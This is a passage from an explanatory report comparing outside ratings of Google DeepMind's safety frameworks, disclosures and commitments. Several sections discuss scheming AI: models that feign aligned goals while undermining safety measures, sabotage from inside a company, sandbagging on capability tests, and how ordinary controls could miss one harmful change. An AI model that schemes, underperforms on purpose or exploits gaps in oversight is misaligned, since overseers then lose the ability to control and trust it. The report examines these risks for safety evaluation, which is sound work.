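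Google's evidence on biology was thinner. It published results from six multiple-choice tests without saying how human experts do on them, and Stein-Perlman believed the model beat experts on at least some. High scores don't contradict Google's conclusion that the model wasn't dangerous, since someone can know the right answers and still fail in a laboratory, but the published results don't support it. Google reached that conclusion mainly because, in open-ended testing, the model didn't consistently help testers past every key obstacle to making a weapon. Google gave no details of that testing.

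Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found a similar imbalance. About 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations were automatically graded question-and-answer tests, compared with roughly 50% at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic. Results from such tests are easy to compare across companies, but models soon get nearly everything right, and it is unclear what a high score means for the risk of an attack.

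### Safeguards, security and scheming

Later in 2025, Google and three rivals began saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, so their safety claims came to depend on safeguards. Stein-Perlman assessed those safeguards in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. His comments there also help explain Google's low scores in three AI Lab Watch categories.

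Google got 4% for misuse prevention, which covers safeguards on models that outside developers reach over the internet. It used classifiers, automated filters that can block dangerous answers, but had published almost nothing about them, not even that they blocked answers. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had described their filters and given decent evidence that they were hard to bypass. Stein-Perlman could hardly give Google credit for protections he couldn't examine, so the 4% is a better guide to how much Google had told the public about its filters than to how well they worked.

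Under the security category's very high standard, a company should be ready to protect its model weights and code from top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. In *What AI companies should do*, Stein-Perlman writes that even level 5, the top of RAND's scale, will probably be too weak by then. Google's plans stopped at level 4. SaferAI gave Google 63% for setting security targets, but AI Lab Watch gave it only 5% for security because Stein-Perlman judged whether the company was preparing to stop attacks by a state.

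Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch found Google's claim to have reached security level 2 "totally credible", a stronger endorsement than he gave xAI's security claims. He still thought level 2 was too low for the models of 2025, because criminals might steal and publish the weights, and he wanted Google to reach level 3.

Stein-Perlman uses "scheming" to mean that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. He worries most about internal deployment, where a model may have access to the company's code and computers. *Companies' safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI*, from 2024, argues that plans such as Google's first framework were mainly meant to stop people from accessing dangerous abilities. A filter on outside users would not stop a model that is already working inside the company and trying to escape.

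Google had begun to deal with this by July 2025. Stein-Perlman welcomed the material on deceptive models in version 2.0, but found it "not very commitment-y". He later called Google's approach to misaligned models a good plan in the abstract, but said it wasn't credible without more detail, especially from a company that disclosed so little about its other safeguards. Google scored 8% in the category, while the other six companies scored 2% or 3%.

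### Research, planning and sharing information

Google's best score was 56%, for research. Companies earn points in this category for publishing work on extreme risks for other developers to use, and for helping outside researchers through mentoring and deep access to models. *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a survey of AI safety work, lists Google teams working on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), supervising models whose work is hard for people to judge, and keeping control of models that might resist. Publishing such work can also reduce danger at other companies, so it reasonably counts toward the score, but it is weaker evidence that Google applies the findings to Gemini.

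The planning category covers preparing for the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon and that making them safe proves hard. Google got 26%, nearly twice Anthropic's score, and OpenAI got zero. Google had published a long research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which probably helped. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.) Planning made up only 6% of the overall score, so Google's lead over Anthropic in this category was worth less than one point.

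Google scored 13% on sharing information about incidents, risks and abilities, far below Anthropic's 35% and OpenAI's 32%. It also scored less than half of xAI's 28%, which is odd because Stein-Perlman had written a few weeks earlier that xAI didn't test its models for dangerous abilities at all. Part of the explanation may be that the category also gives companies credit for keeping some capabilities research private, so a company that publishes as much as Google could lose points.

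### The 2024 criticism and Google DeepMind's reply

Stein-Perlman had been criticising the framework since the day after Google published it. In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), he granted that the danger categories were good and the testing plans reasonable. His main objection was that the framework contained no commitments, and that Google often used the word "aim" but never used "commit".

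He also thought the text was too vague to turn into a commitment. Google described five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but didn't say which ones a model would need after reaching a given danger threshold. It would draw up a response plan once a model had set off the warning tests, so it could run every test on schedule and then decide how to respond.

Six of the seven original thresholds seemed high to him, in that a model reaching them would be a very big deal. He added that nobody could call a threshold too high without knowing what safeguards Google would have in place before a model reached it. One commenter went further and guessed that existing jailbreak protections would already be inadequate for a model slightly below the first biology threshold.

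Rohin Shah, whom 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, introduced on its podcast as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, replied under the post. He corrected several readings of the text:

- "Deployment" meant external deployment unless Google said otherwise, though the threshold for AI research would require thinking about internal use as well.
- Google meant its three-monthly tests to continue after a model's release. He blamed poor wording for the confusion.
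- The framework left out many of RAND's security measures because Google already had them, including a programme against insider threats and advanced attack exercises.

Stein-Perlman accepted the first two points and amended his post. He deferred to Shah on security, saying he knew little about the subject. Stein-Perlman is a careful reader, but he had taken Google's silence about some protections as a sign that it might lack them. Google could have prevented this with a few more sentences.

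Shah agreed that the framework dealt only with misuse and said Google would need to do more about misaligned models. Google had started with misuse because that danger seemed likely to appear first. That prediction has held up reasonably well, given that Google was warning about biological misuse by 2025. But Stein-Perlman was less concerned with which danger would come first than with which would be larger and harder to prevent.

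Shah defended Google's caution about making commitments. He wrote that the science was young and that Google preferred to try the framework for a while before binding itself. Meanwhile, it was already testing models for dangerous abilities and publishing results, as it had for Gemini 1.5. He was glad that Google's leaders took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones to make.

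Shah's argument was a fair defence of a first version, and Stein-Perlman's own record gave it some support. In *New page*, a 2024 post announcing a list of companies' integrity incidents, he praised Google DeepMind for mostly avoiding being caught lying or breaking promises. When a reader asked how much weight to give Google's short entry, he advised caution because he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and heard more about Anthropic, and because companies that make more public commitments have more chances to break them. A company can keep a clean record by promising little, so Shah's argument gets weaker the longer the trial period lasts.

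### How much depends on one person's judgement

Stein-Perlman chose the criteria, set the weights and judged the evidence. He called the weights and many of the scores largely "judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers. One reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, his announcement of the rebuilt scorecard, asked why the site then displayed so many numbers. He answered that they conveyed real information and were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Even a score of 100% would not show that a company was safe, because the criteria don't cover everything that matters.

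The category weights are hard to interpret because they combine how important a category is with how much the public evidence reveals about it. For example, Stein-Perlman considers the theft of model weights a much larger problem than misuse by online customers, yet extreme security and misuse prevention both count for 12%. Readers can't tell how much he lowered security's weight to account for how little of it outsiders can see.

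The order of the top three doesn't depend on AI Lab Watch's exact weights. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score 26%, Google 20% and OpenAI 15%. For Google to catch Anthropic, the three categories where Google led would have to make up about 73% of the total weight instead of 39%, assuming they kept their relative sizes.

Google's lead over OpenAI was less secure. By the last version of the site, Google's research score had fallen from 56% to 52%, while OpenAI had gained a little on risk assessment, scheming and misuse. Despite a small fall in OpenAI's research score, these changes narrowed the gap from 3.6 points to about 2.1. A second judge could easily have disagreed with Stein-Perlman by that much. *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, a review from June 2024, was more favorable to OpenAI's framework than he was, and a commenter on his post thought he had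 rewarded Anthropic for leaving the hardest questions unanswered.

His view of the danger affects the totals more than the ranking. Scheming and extreme security make up a third of the weight, and no company scored above 8% on either. If a reader who thought these dangers remote left them out, Google's total would rise to 28%. Anthropic's would rise further, to about 40%, because Google had the best scores in both categories. His emphasis on scheming and state hackers therefore lowered Google's total but helped it slightly against its closest rivals.

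## Academic rubrics and expert reviews of the text

Zach Stein-Perlman set AI Lab Watch's weights and scores largely on his own judgement. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, GovAI researchers Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a method that could draw on many judges. Experts could grade a framework from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard") on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help them decide.

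"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" doesn't grade Google DeepMind or any other company. The paper includes a table of grades for five hypothetical frameworks, and only four companies had published a real one at the time. Nobody appears to have published grades for Google DeepMind based on the rubric since then.

### How the rubric works

| Question | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
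| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy |
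| Can outsiders check? | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| | External scrutiny | Expert review, implementation audits |

SaferAI scores only what a company has written down. Many of the indicators in Alaga and colleagues' rubric depend on facts that a framework is unlikely to contain, such as whether the safety staff have enough time and money, or whether a product team can interfere with their work. The rubric also covers danger thresholds that are set too high, which SaferAI's method can't detect. Under the credibility criterion, graders judge whether the evidence supports the company's choice of threshold. Alaga and colleagues don't want graders to give credit just for following current best practice, because the ideal framework might be much stricter.

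The rubric is hard to use. The paper acknowledges that few people have the expertise to judge credibility or robustness, that graders may disagree, and that the middle grades are hard to tell apart. For example, the difference between a B and a C is whether a framework has "minor areas for improvement" or "notable areas for improvement." A company also can't learn from its grade what to change. SaferAI's checklists are better for this because they describe what a good answer looks like.

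The authors suggest three ways to collect grades:

- **Survey:** ideally, more than 20 independent experts grade each framework and give their reasons.
- **Delphi study:** experts complete the same survey, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning, discuss it in a workshop and then revise their grades. Some may defer to a leading expert instead of the best argument.
- **Audit:** outsiders see confidential documents and interview staff. This gives the best evidence on whether a company follows its framework, but it takes longer and needs the company's cooperation.

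Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else "would not be praiseworthy". For anyone who still wants one, they suggest multiplying the scores for the three categories.

Multiplying scores instead of averaging them can change which framework ranks higher. If one framework scores 0.9 for adherence, 0.9 for assurance and 0.1 for effectiveness, and another scores 0.5 on all three, the first has the higher average (0.63 against 0.5) but the lower product (0.081 against 0.125). SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both use averages, so a company can make up for a near-zero score in one area with good scores elsewhere.

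The suggested formula also gives each category a weight, but the weights couldn't affect a ranking because doubling one would double every company's result. To make effectiveness count for more, graders would have to raise its score to a higher power.

### What a grader would need from Google

The ownership indicator measures whether it is clear who is responsible for implementing the framework. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". A grader can't tell from this how Google has divided up the work.

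To judge ownership, the grader would need to know who carries out each of the framework's five steps and who makes up the "appropriate governance function" that approves a release. For the oversight indicator, the grader would also need to know whether the people checking the work are separate from those doing it.

Google may well have all of this in internal documents. An auditor could ask for them, interview staff and give a good grade if the answers were sound. A survey respondent would have only the published text, so the same company could get very different grades depending on the method.

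Google's wording closely resembles the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes in its comparison of frameworks. Companies that sign the code commit to "clearly define responsibilities" for managing risks "across all levels of the organisation". The code lists four kinds of responsibility: overseeing the risk process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring a board or similar body that it is adequate. Google states that it has met the general requirement but does not break down responsibilities in this way. A sentence on each kind would give graders much of the information they need.

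### What METR's comparison records

In the December 9, 2025 edition of its report, METR looks for nine common elements in twelve companies' frameworks and quotes the passages where it finds them, but it does not grade the frameworks. It lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework under all nine elements.

| Element | Companies that have it | What METR quotes from Google |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | CCLs for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment |
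| Security for model weights | 11 | Recommended levels from 2 to 4 |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | Safeguards, a safety case and internal approval |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | When Google will consider the risk acceptable |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | The same passage |
| Bringing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Testers try to give the model suitable tools |
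| Timing of tests | 9 | Before the first outside release, then if abilities grow |
| Accountability | 12 | An aim to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
| Updates to the framework | 12 | At least once a year |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, G42 and Microsoft also have all nine elements. SaferAI's scores for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and G42 range from 20% to 34%, so having all nine is weak evidence of how strong a framework is.

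METR defines the elements on halting as commitments to stop if dangerous abilities emerge before adequate safeguards are ready. In the passage METR quotes, Google writes that a model at a misuse CCL "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" if, "for example", its safeguards and security are good enough. Read strictly, this describes when Google may proceed but doesn't commit it to stopping otherwise, and "for example" leaves room for other grounds for proceeding. Microsoft writes much more plainly that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment".

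For deployment, METR could have quoted Google's firmer requirement of internal approval before an outside release, but it quotes that requirement under deployment safeguards.

Google has no similar rule for development. In version 3.1, Google drops the words "for example", which is a small improvement, but also states that deployment safeguards are not a condition for further development. That leaves only the security condition, which Google can meet by judging its own security adequate. METR's entry is therefore fair for deployment but generous for development. Companies that sign the EU code, by contrast, commit that they "will only proceed" with developing a model if its risks are acceptable.

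Google's entries on timing and accountability are also weaker than they look. METR describes the timing element as "concrete timelines", and Microsoft and Anthropic both give six-month intervals, but Google has dropped its fixed intervals. For accountability, METR quotes Google's aim to share information with governments, while G42 lists the four officials on its governance board.

METR notes that some of the policies differ substantially and doesn't present its table as a ranking. The quotations are more useful than the table because readers can compare the companies' wording for themselves.

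The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review, found that many frameworks don't explicitly link a model's abilities to their real-world effects. Google's misuse thresholds do refer to harm, but Google never explains how much harm counts as severe.

### A GovAI member's review of version 3.1

That difficulty is one of the main criticisms in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the 2026 review by a member of GovAI. The reviewer nevertheless calls the update "a meaningful improvement".

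The reviewer particularly likes the new TCLs because they make Google deal with a risk before it becomes severe. The reviewer also welcomes Security Level 2+ because more people now recognise insiders as a serious threat to AI companies. The clearer five-step process makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its legal duties, including when it reassesses an updated model.

The reviewer also tentatively praises Google for keeping a single framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document to comply with California's SB 53 and EU rules, and the reviewer considers these extra documents unnecessary. A single document is easier for outsiders to rate, but the legal pressure to write "may" instead of "will" could then affect the whole framework.

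The reviewer first criticizes the framework on external accountability. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but it doesn't say when it would do so, what the experts would do or what information they would get. Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions, and the reviewer suggests that Google could publish similar reports on the overall risk from its models.

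The reviewer also wants Google to distinguish more clearly between "significant" and "severe" harm from CBRN weapons. Google defines neither word, even in its new glossary. The distinction matters because only a model at the CCL needs a safety case.

California's SB 53 treats an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as catastrophic, while Alaga and colleagues set their threshold for catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs. A model that could help a small group carry out an attack that kills 500 people would need a safety case if Google used a figure like California's for severe harm, but might not if Google used one like Alaga and colleagues'.

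The reviewer calls the definition of the stealth TCL "notably vague", though it is "arguably the most important TCL to get right". The wording is cautious in that doubt alone is enough to trigger the TCL. But Google doesn't explain what would count as ruling the danger out or, as the reviewer points out, which tests it would use. Google can also accept the risk from a model above this threshold if it thinks the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

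The reviewer's complaint that the governance section is thin is similar to SaferAI's criticism of version 3.0 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The reviewer also says that Google could better justify its choice of thresholds.

The review gives its author's own views, not GovAI's official position. It also isn't independent of the rubric. Its author thanks four people for feedback, including rubric co-authors Markus Anderljung and Jonas Freund (credited there as Schuett).

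### GovAI's ties to Google DeepMind

GovAI has close personal ties to Google DeepMind. Its founder and former director, Allan Dafoe, is now the company's Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. GovAI's *Team* page lists him as an affiliate, along with Joslyn Barnhart, William Isaac and Andrew Trask, who also work at Google DeepMind. Freund was once a policy intern at the company, according to his profile, *Jonas Schuett*, on an OECD website. He regularly advises frontier AI companies, according to GovAI's *Jonas Freund* page.

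The overlap was greater when the rubric came out in 2024, because a GovAI trustee was then helping to run one of the few frameworks the rubric could have graded. Dafoe had helped write Google's announcement of the first framework that May. A July 2024 biography on his *Select Recorded Talks* page lists him as both a trustee of GovAI and the director overseeing Google DeepMind's work on dangerous capability tests and mitigation protocols.

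Dafoe is not among the four board members GovAI now lists. Under GovAI's older conflict-of-interest policy, written when he chaired its advisory board, staff and affiliates were to withdraw from decisions where they had a moderate or strong conflict. At that time, GovAI also didn't accept donations from for-profit organisations.

There is no sign that Google DeepMind influenced the rubric or the review. If the ties had an effect, they more likely made the review more lenient than harsher, so its criticisms are probably more reliable than its praise. GovAI is also tied to another rater, SaferAI, whose head of research, Malcolm Murray, is a GovAI affiliate.

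### An outside review of a safety case

All of these reviews deal with what Google promises to do. Another group examined one of its safety cases.

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, they argued, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation. They used tests to support their claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities. The stealth TCL in version 3.1 concerns the same two abilities, so Google may well use similar tests for it.

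*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months checking the safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for examining safety arguments that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop. SaferAI is one of their listed affiliations, so their work isn't fully independent of SaferAI's rating.

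The reviewers read version 3.0 of the framework to find out the safety case's purpose, but they couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. They also found no definition of severe harm in the safety case. Google DeepMind researchers had written elsewhere that society should decide whether a given harm is severe. The reviewers replied that until society agrees, Google has to make clear what scale of harm it means. They used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

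The reviewers also found that version 3.0 treated misuse and misalignment separately and didn't cover a combination of the two, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. They asked whether "internal deployment" meant use at Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Version 3.1, published ten days before their paper, resolves this by defining internal deployments as releases restricted to Google employees.

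They mainly challenged Google's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which implied that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

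CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both cases were also accidents, whereas Google was concerned with deliberate sabotage. They still show that ordinary controls can miss a single harmful change, and a scheming model might be able to exploit that without much stealth.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the tests gave moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on Google's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. For instance, Google hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers also pointed out that situational awareness makes a product more useful. Google therefore has a commercial reason to increase this ability, even though its safety case depends on the model lacking it.

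The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, though they didn't know whether Google had used it to make one. If the case was only research, some of the gaps matter less, such as the missing details about who would use the model and for what. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, and considered the shortcomings typical of the field. But the framework doesn't require anyone outside Google to accept a safety case before a model is released, so a case with similar gaps could still pass.

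## Scores for disclosure and for keeping promises

Barrett and colleagues could check Google's safety case only because Google had published it. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) measures how much AI developers make public. In the December 2025 edition of its Foundation Model Transparency Index, Google scored 41 out of 100 and ranked fifth of thirteen companies. A separate academic study checked sixteen companies against promises they had made to the White House, and Google scored 77% and ranked third.

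### How Stanford awards its points

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, such as Gemini, that developers can build into many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no items worth one point each. Thirty-four items concern the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its risks, safeguards and release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it.

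Google, one of seven companies that wrote their own reports, answered every item for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers compiled reports on six companies that didn't, including Anthropic. Two researchers then scored each item separately, agreeing 89% of the time and settling the rest by discussion. Each company could see its scores and clarify or add to its disclosures, which raised the average total by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts in, though Anthropic wrote no report and still scored 46 points, more than Google.

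Companies earn points for disclosing their practices, whether or not those practices are good. One item covers safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against outsiders who test a model in good faith. A company earns the point by describing such a policy or by stating plainly that it has none. Google got zero because it cited the rules of its researcher programme, which don't amount to a general policy, and didn't say that it lacked one.

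IBM led with 95 points, ahead of Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller firms that also sell mainly to businesses. Google's score was almost exactly the average. The other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, also scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

Google got 8 of the 34 points for resources, 13 of the 30 for the model and 20 of the 36 for use. It told Stanford that details of its training data could help attackers tamper with the data or extract private information, and that figures on computing power could give away trade secrets. These are reasonable concerns for a leading developer. IBM got all 34 points for resources, which shows that a company can disclose this much, but IBM's model was small and openly released, so it had less to protect.

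Few of the items on resources have much to do with severe risk. Google's score fell as much for not stating how much water it used in training as for not showing how well its safeguards work. The individual items are therefore a better guide to the framework than the total.

Google's total was six points lower than in 2024, but that doesn't show that Google had become more secretive. Only nine of the 100 items were unchanged from the 2024 edition, and 55 were new. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also explains that the researchers made several items stricter so that companies earned points only for useful information. The average score across companies fell further, from 58 to about 41, though the group of companies also changed.

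### The items on risk and safeguards

The table gives the percentage of points each company won on four groups of items.

| Group | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | Average of thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 20 | 60 | 60 | 32 |
| Safeguards built into the model | 40 | 80 | 80 | 37 |
| Release | 88 | 75 | 63 | 69 |
| Monitoring after release | 43 | 57 | 71 | 43 |

OpenAI ranked below Google overall, though it disclosed far more about risks and safeguards. Google offset this with higher scores in other areas, including resources, where OpenAI scored at most three points.

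Stanford CRFM published Google's answers with a reason for each score. About 21 of the items deal with risks, safeguards, security, outside testing or accountability, and Google earned points on 11 of them. It got points for listing the risks it considers, its danger thresholds, the stages of a release and the training methods it uses to make the model safer. It also got points for paying outsiders who find security flaws and explaining how it handles their reports.

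One of Google's zeros looks worse than it is, because Google failed the item over everyday harms rather than the severe ones that its framework covers. Stanford wanted test results for most of the risks on Google's list. Google had given results for the four areas in its framework, but not precise figures for the six kinds of harmful content that its policies ban, such as hate speech and harassment.

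The zero for showing how well its safeguards work is more serious. Google compared successive versions of Gemini, but it didn't compare the same model with and without safeguards. Readers need that comparison to judge a safety case that relies on the safeguards. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned this point.

Google also lost three points on outside testing, although it described the testing at length. Outside groups had early access to the model, could turn the safety filters down or off, chose their own methods and wrote their reports independently. Google paid them for their time. But it gave no numbers and named none of the groups, referring only to "a government body", so nobody can ask them what they found or whether they had enough time.

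Stanford was generous with some of the points it gave Google. To show how it protects the model's weights from theft, Google cited its Secure AI Framework, which is general guidance on securing AI systems. Most of its answer was about other attacks, such as malicious prompts, but Stanford found the relevant measures on a linked website and gave Google the point. Google has published a list of sensible precautions, but this is weak evidence of how well it guards Gemini.

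Stanford also gave Google a point for protecting whistleblowers, because Google's code of conduct bans retaliation against staff who report violations. SaferAI gave it zero on this because the framework doesn't mention such protection. Both scores follow from the raters' rules, though Stanford's criterion also mentions how a company investigates reports and whether outsiders oversee the process, and the passage Google quoted covers neither.

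Stanford gave Google the point for internal oversight based on two of the councils named in version 2.0 of the framework. One of them, the Responsibility and Safety Council, had reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had removed the councils from the framework by the time Stanford published the score, so it would have to describe them elsewhere to earn the point again.

Klyman, who helped lead the Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that all the scores were final before then and that another author reviewed Klyman's work. Google's middling result gives little reason to suspect favouritism.

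### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, each based on a passage from the original text. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024.

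Two researchers scored each test separately and agreed about 76% of the time, well below the rate for the Transparency Index. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as to "advance privacy", where it is hard to say what a company must do. All the authors discussed the disputed scores before settling them.

Google passed 23 of the 30 tests, or 76.7%. OpenAI scored 83.3% and Anthropic 80%. The average was 53.3%.

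| Commitment | Google | Average | What the researchers didn't find for Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 67 | 35 | Testing of every kind of risk listed in the promise |
| Sharing information | 75 | 53 | Non-public sharing with government |
| Security of model weights | 33 | 23 | Secure storage of weights; a programme to detect insider threats |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 50 | 34 | A dedicated bounty, contest or prize |
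| Marking AI-made content | 100 | 92 | Nothing missing |
| Public reporting | 86 | 64 | A report on the adversarial testing behind release decisions |
| Research on risks to society | 100 | 55 | Nothing missing |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67 | 35 | Help for citizens to understand AI |

Google ranks third when every test counts equally. This gives more weight to commitments with more tests, and Google did well on public reporting, which has seven tests. If the eight commitments counted equally instead, Google would score 72% and drop to fourth, just behind Microsoft at 74%.

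Google did worst on weight security, the commitment closest to the framework's security levels. Wang and colleagues found evidence that it limited access to the weights to staff who needed it, but no evidence of the other two measures. SaferAI gave Google its best score for security targets. The two results are compatible, because a company can set a clear target and publish little about how it meets it. In a 2024 blog comment, Shah told Stein-Perlman that Google already had a programme against insider threats, which suggests that some of the measures Wang and colleagues found no evidence of did exist. They wouldn't have counted that comment unless they treated it as the company's own disclosure.

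The study's main weakness is that its scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to report publicly, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, and the company may still have kept it. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make promises in public should also show in public how they keep them, which is a fair standard.

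The scoring was also lenient because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something else that worked against the promise. For example, Meta got a point for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms can hide abuse.

The paper gives the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has full marks in the detailed tables but zero in parts of the text. Google's score is the same throughout.

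Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both this study and the Transparency Index, and they modelled the study's scoring on the Index's first edition. So the two results are not independent checks on Google, even though the questions differ.

An older review gave Google DeepMind a similarly high score. Before the first global AI safety summit in 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' safety policies with 42 practices recommended by the British government. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the results as *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*. Each practice was worth up to two points, with one point for "maybe". Google DeepMind scored 75%, level with Microsoft and behind Anthropic's 82%.

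Google lost most of its points because it had no safety framework at the time. It still scored 75% because the practices covered much else, including data handling, security and research. Stein-Perlman co-wrote the review, so it isn't fully independent of AI Lab Watch's view. The review is now mainly of historical interest.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public "preview" in March 2025, less than three months after the cut-off for the White House study. The six-page model card came three weeks later, and a longer technical report followed in late June.

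In an open letter published that summer by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the lawmakers objected to the delay, the lack of detail about outside testing and Google's refusal to confirm whether government institutes had taken part. They wanted Google to publish safety results on a set timetable for every future model and to name the outside testers.

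Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It also told Fortune that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. This answered one of the complaints, but it came five months after the release. Google's answers to Stanford still referred to an unnamed government body. Naming the institute would have given readers something to check, though it might not have earned the point, because Stanford also wanted to know what kind of testing the institute did.

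Much of the disagreement is about when a model counts as deployed. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model. If Google counted only the final version, it could treat the model card as early rather than late. The lawmakers' definition makes more sense for safety, because people can misuse a model even if it's called a preview. For three weeks, people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro without being able to read how Google had tested it for severe risks.

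Few of the raters' methods register such a delay:

- SaferAI, METR and the GovAI member assessed only the framework's text, so the late card could not affect their results.
- Stein-Perlman assessed the card's contents on AISafetyClaims.org, where lateness mattered less than whether the results supported Google's conclusions.
- Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before the release. Google kept its point for reporting safety evaluations, although critics said the missing card appeared to break the White House commitments too.
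- The Future of Life Institute's panel grades information sharing and governance across the whole company, so its experts could take the delay into account.

The Transparency Index should have been the best place to record the three-week delay. Stanford scored this model, and its item on risk results requires a company to publish them "concurrent with release". Stanford gave Google zero, but cited the missing figures on harmful content rather than the delay. If Google had included those figures in the late card, it might well have won the point.

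### Events since June 2026

The latest AI Safety Index used evidence up to June 3, 2026, and none of the scores described here covers what Google has done since then.

Google reportedly moved a 90-person responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, and two researchers reportedly resigned over safety. The team's move bears most directly on the White House test of whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection passed. Google had made safety assessments part of its pre-launch process and authorised its teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The effect of the move depends on whether the team keeps those powers, its budget and its access to models before release. The move could make the team more independent of the people who build Gemini, or leave it too far away to influence them.

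The resignations are relevant to governance, which the AI Safety Index grades, and to the "empowerment" of safety staff, a criterion in GovAI's rubric. Resignations can be an important warning because employees see things that outsiders can't. But two departures from a large company don't show how it treats safety staff in general. A rater would need to know what the researchers objected to, whether they raised it internally and how Google responded.

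There is more public information about the restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), the September 30 announcement, presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Trusted cyber defenders got access first, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026). Paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were to follow, with no confirmed date for everyone else. Kavukcuoglu announced general access in a second post on October 13.

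Google cited safety as the reason for the restriction. Starting with defenders fits that explanation because it gives them a chance to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. The next step fits less well, because paying for a subscription doesn't show that someone is trustworthy. The restriction also lasted only about two weeks, which is little time to repair widely used software. A gradual launch can also help a company manage demand, so the order of access alone doesn't show how much safety influenced the decision.

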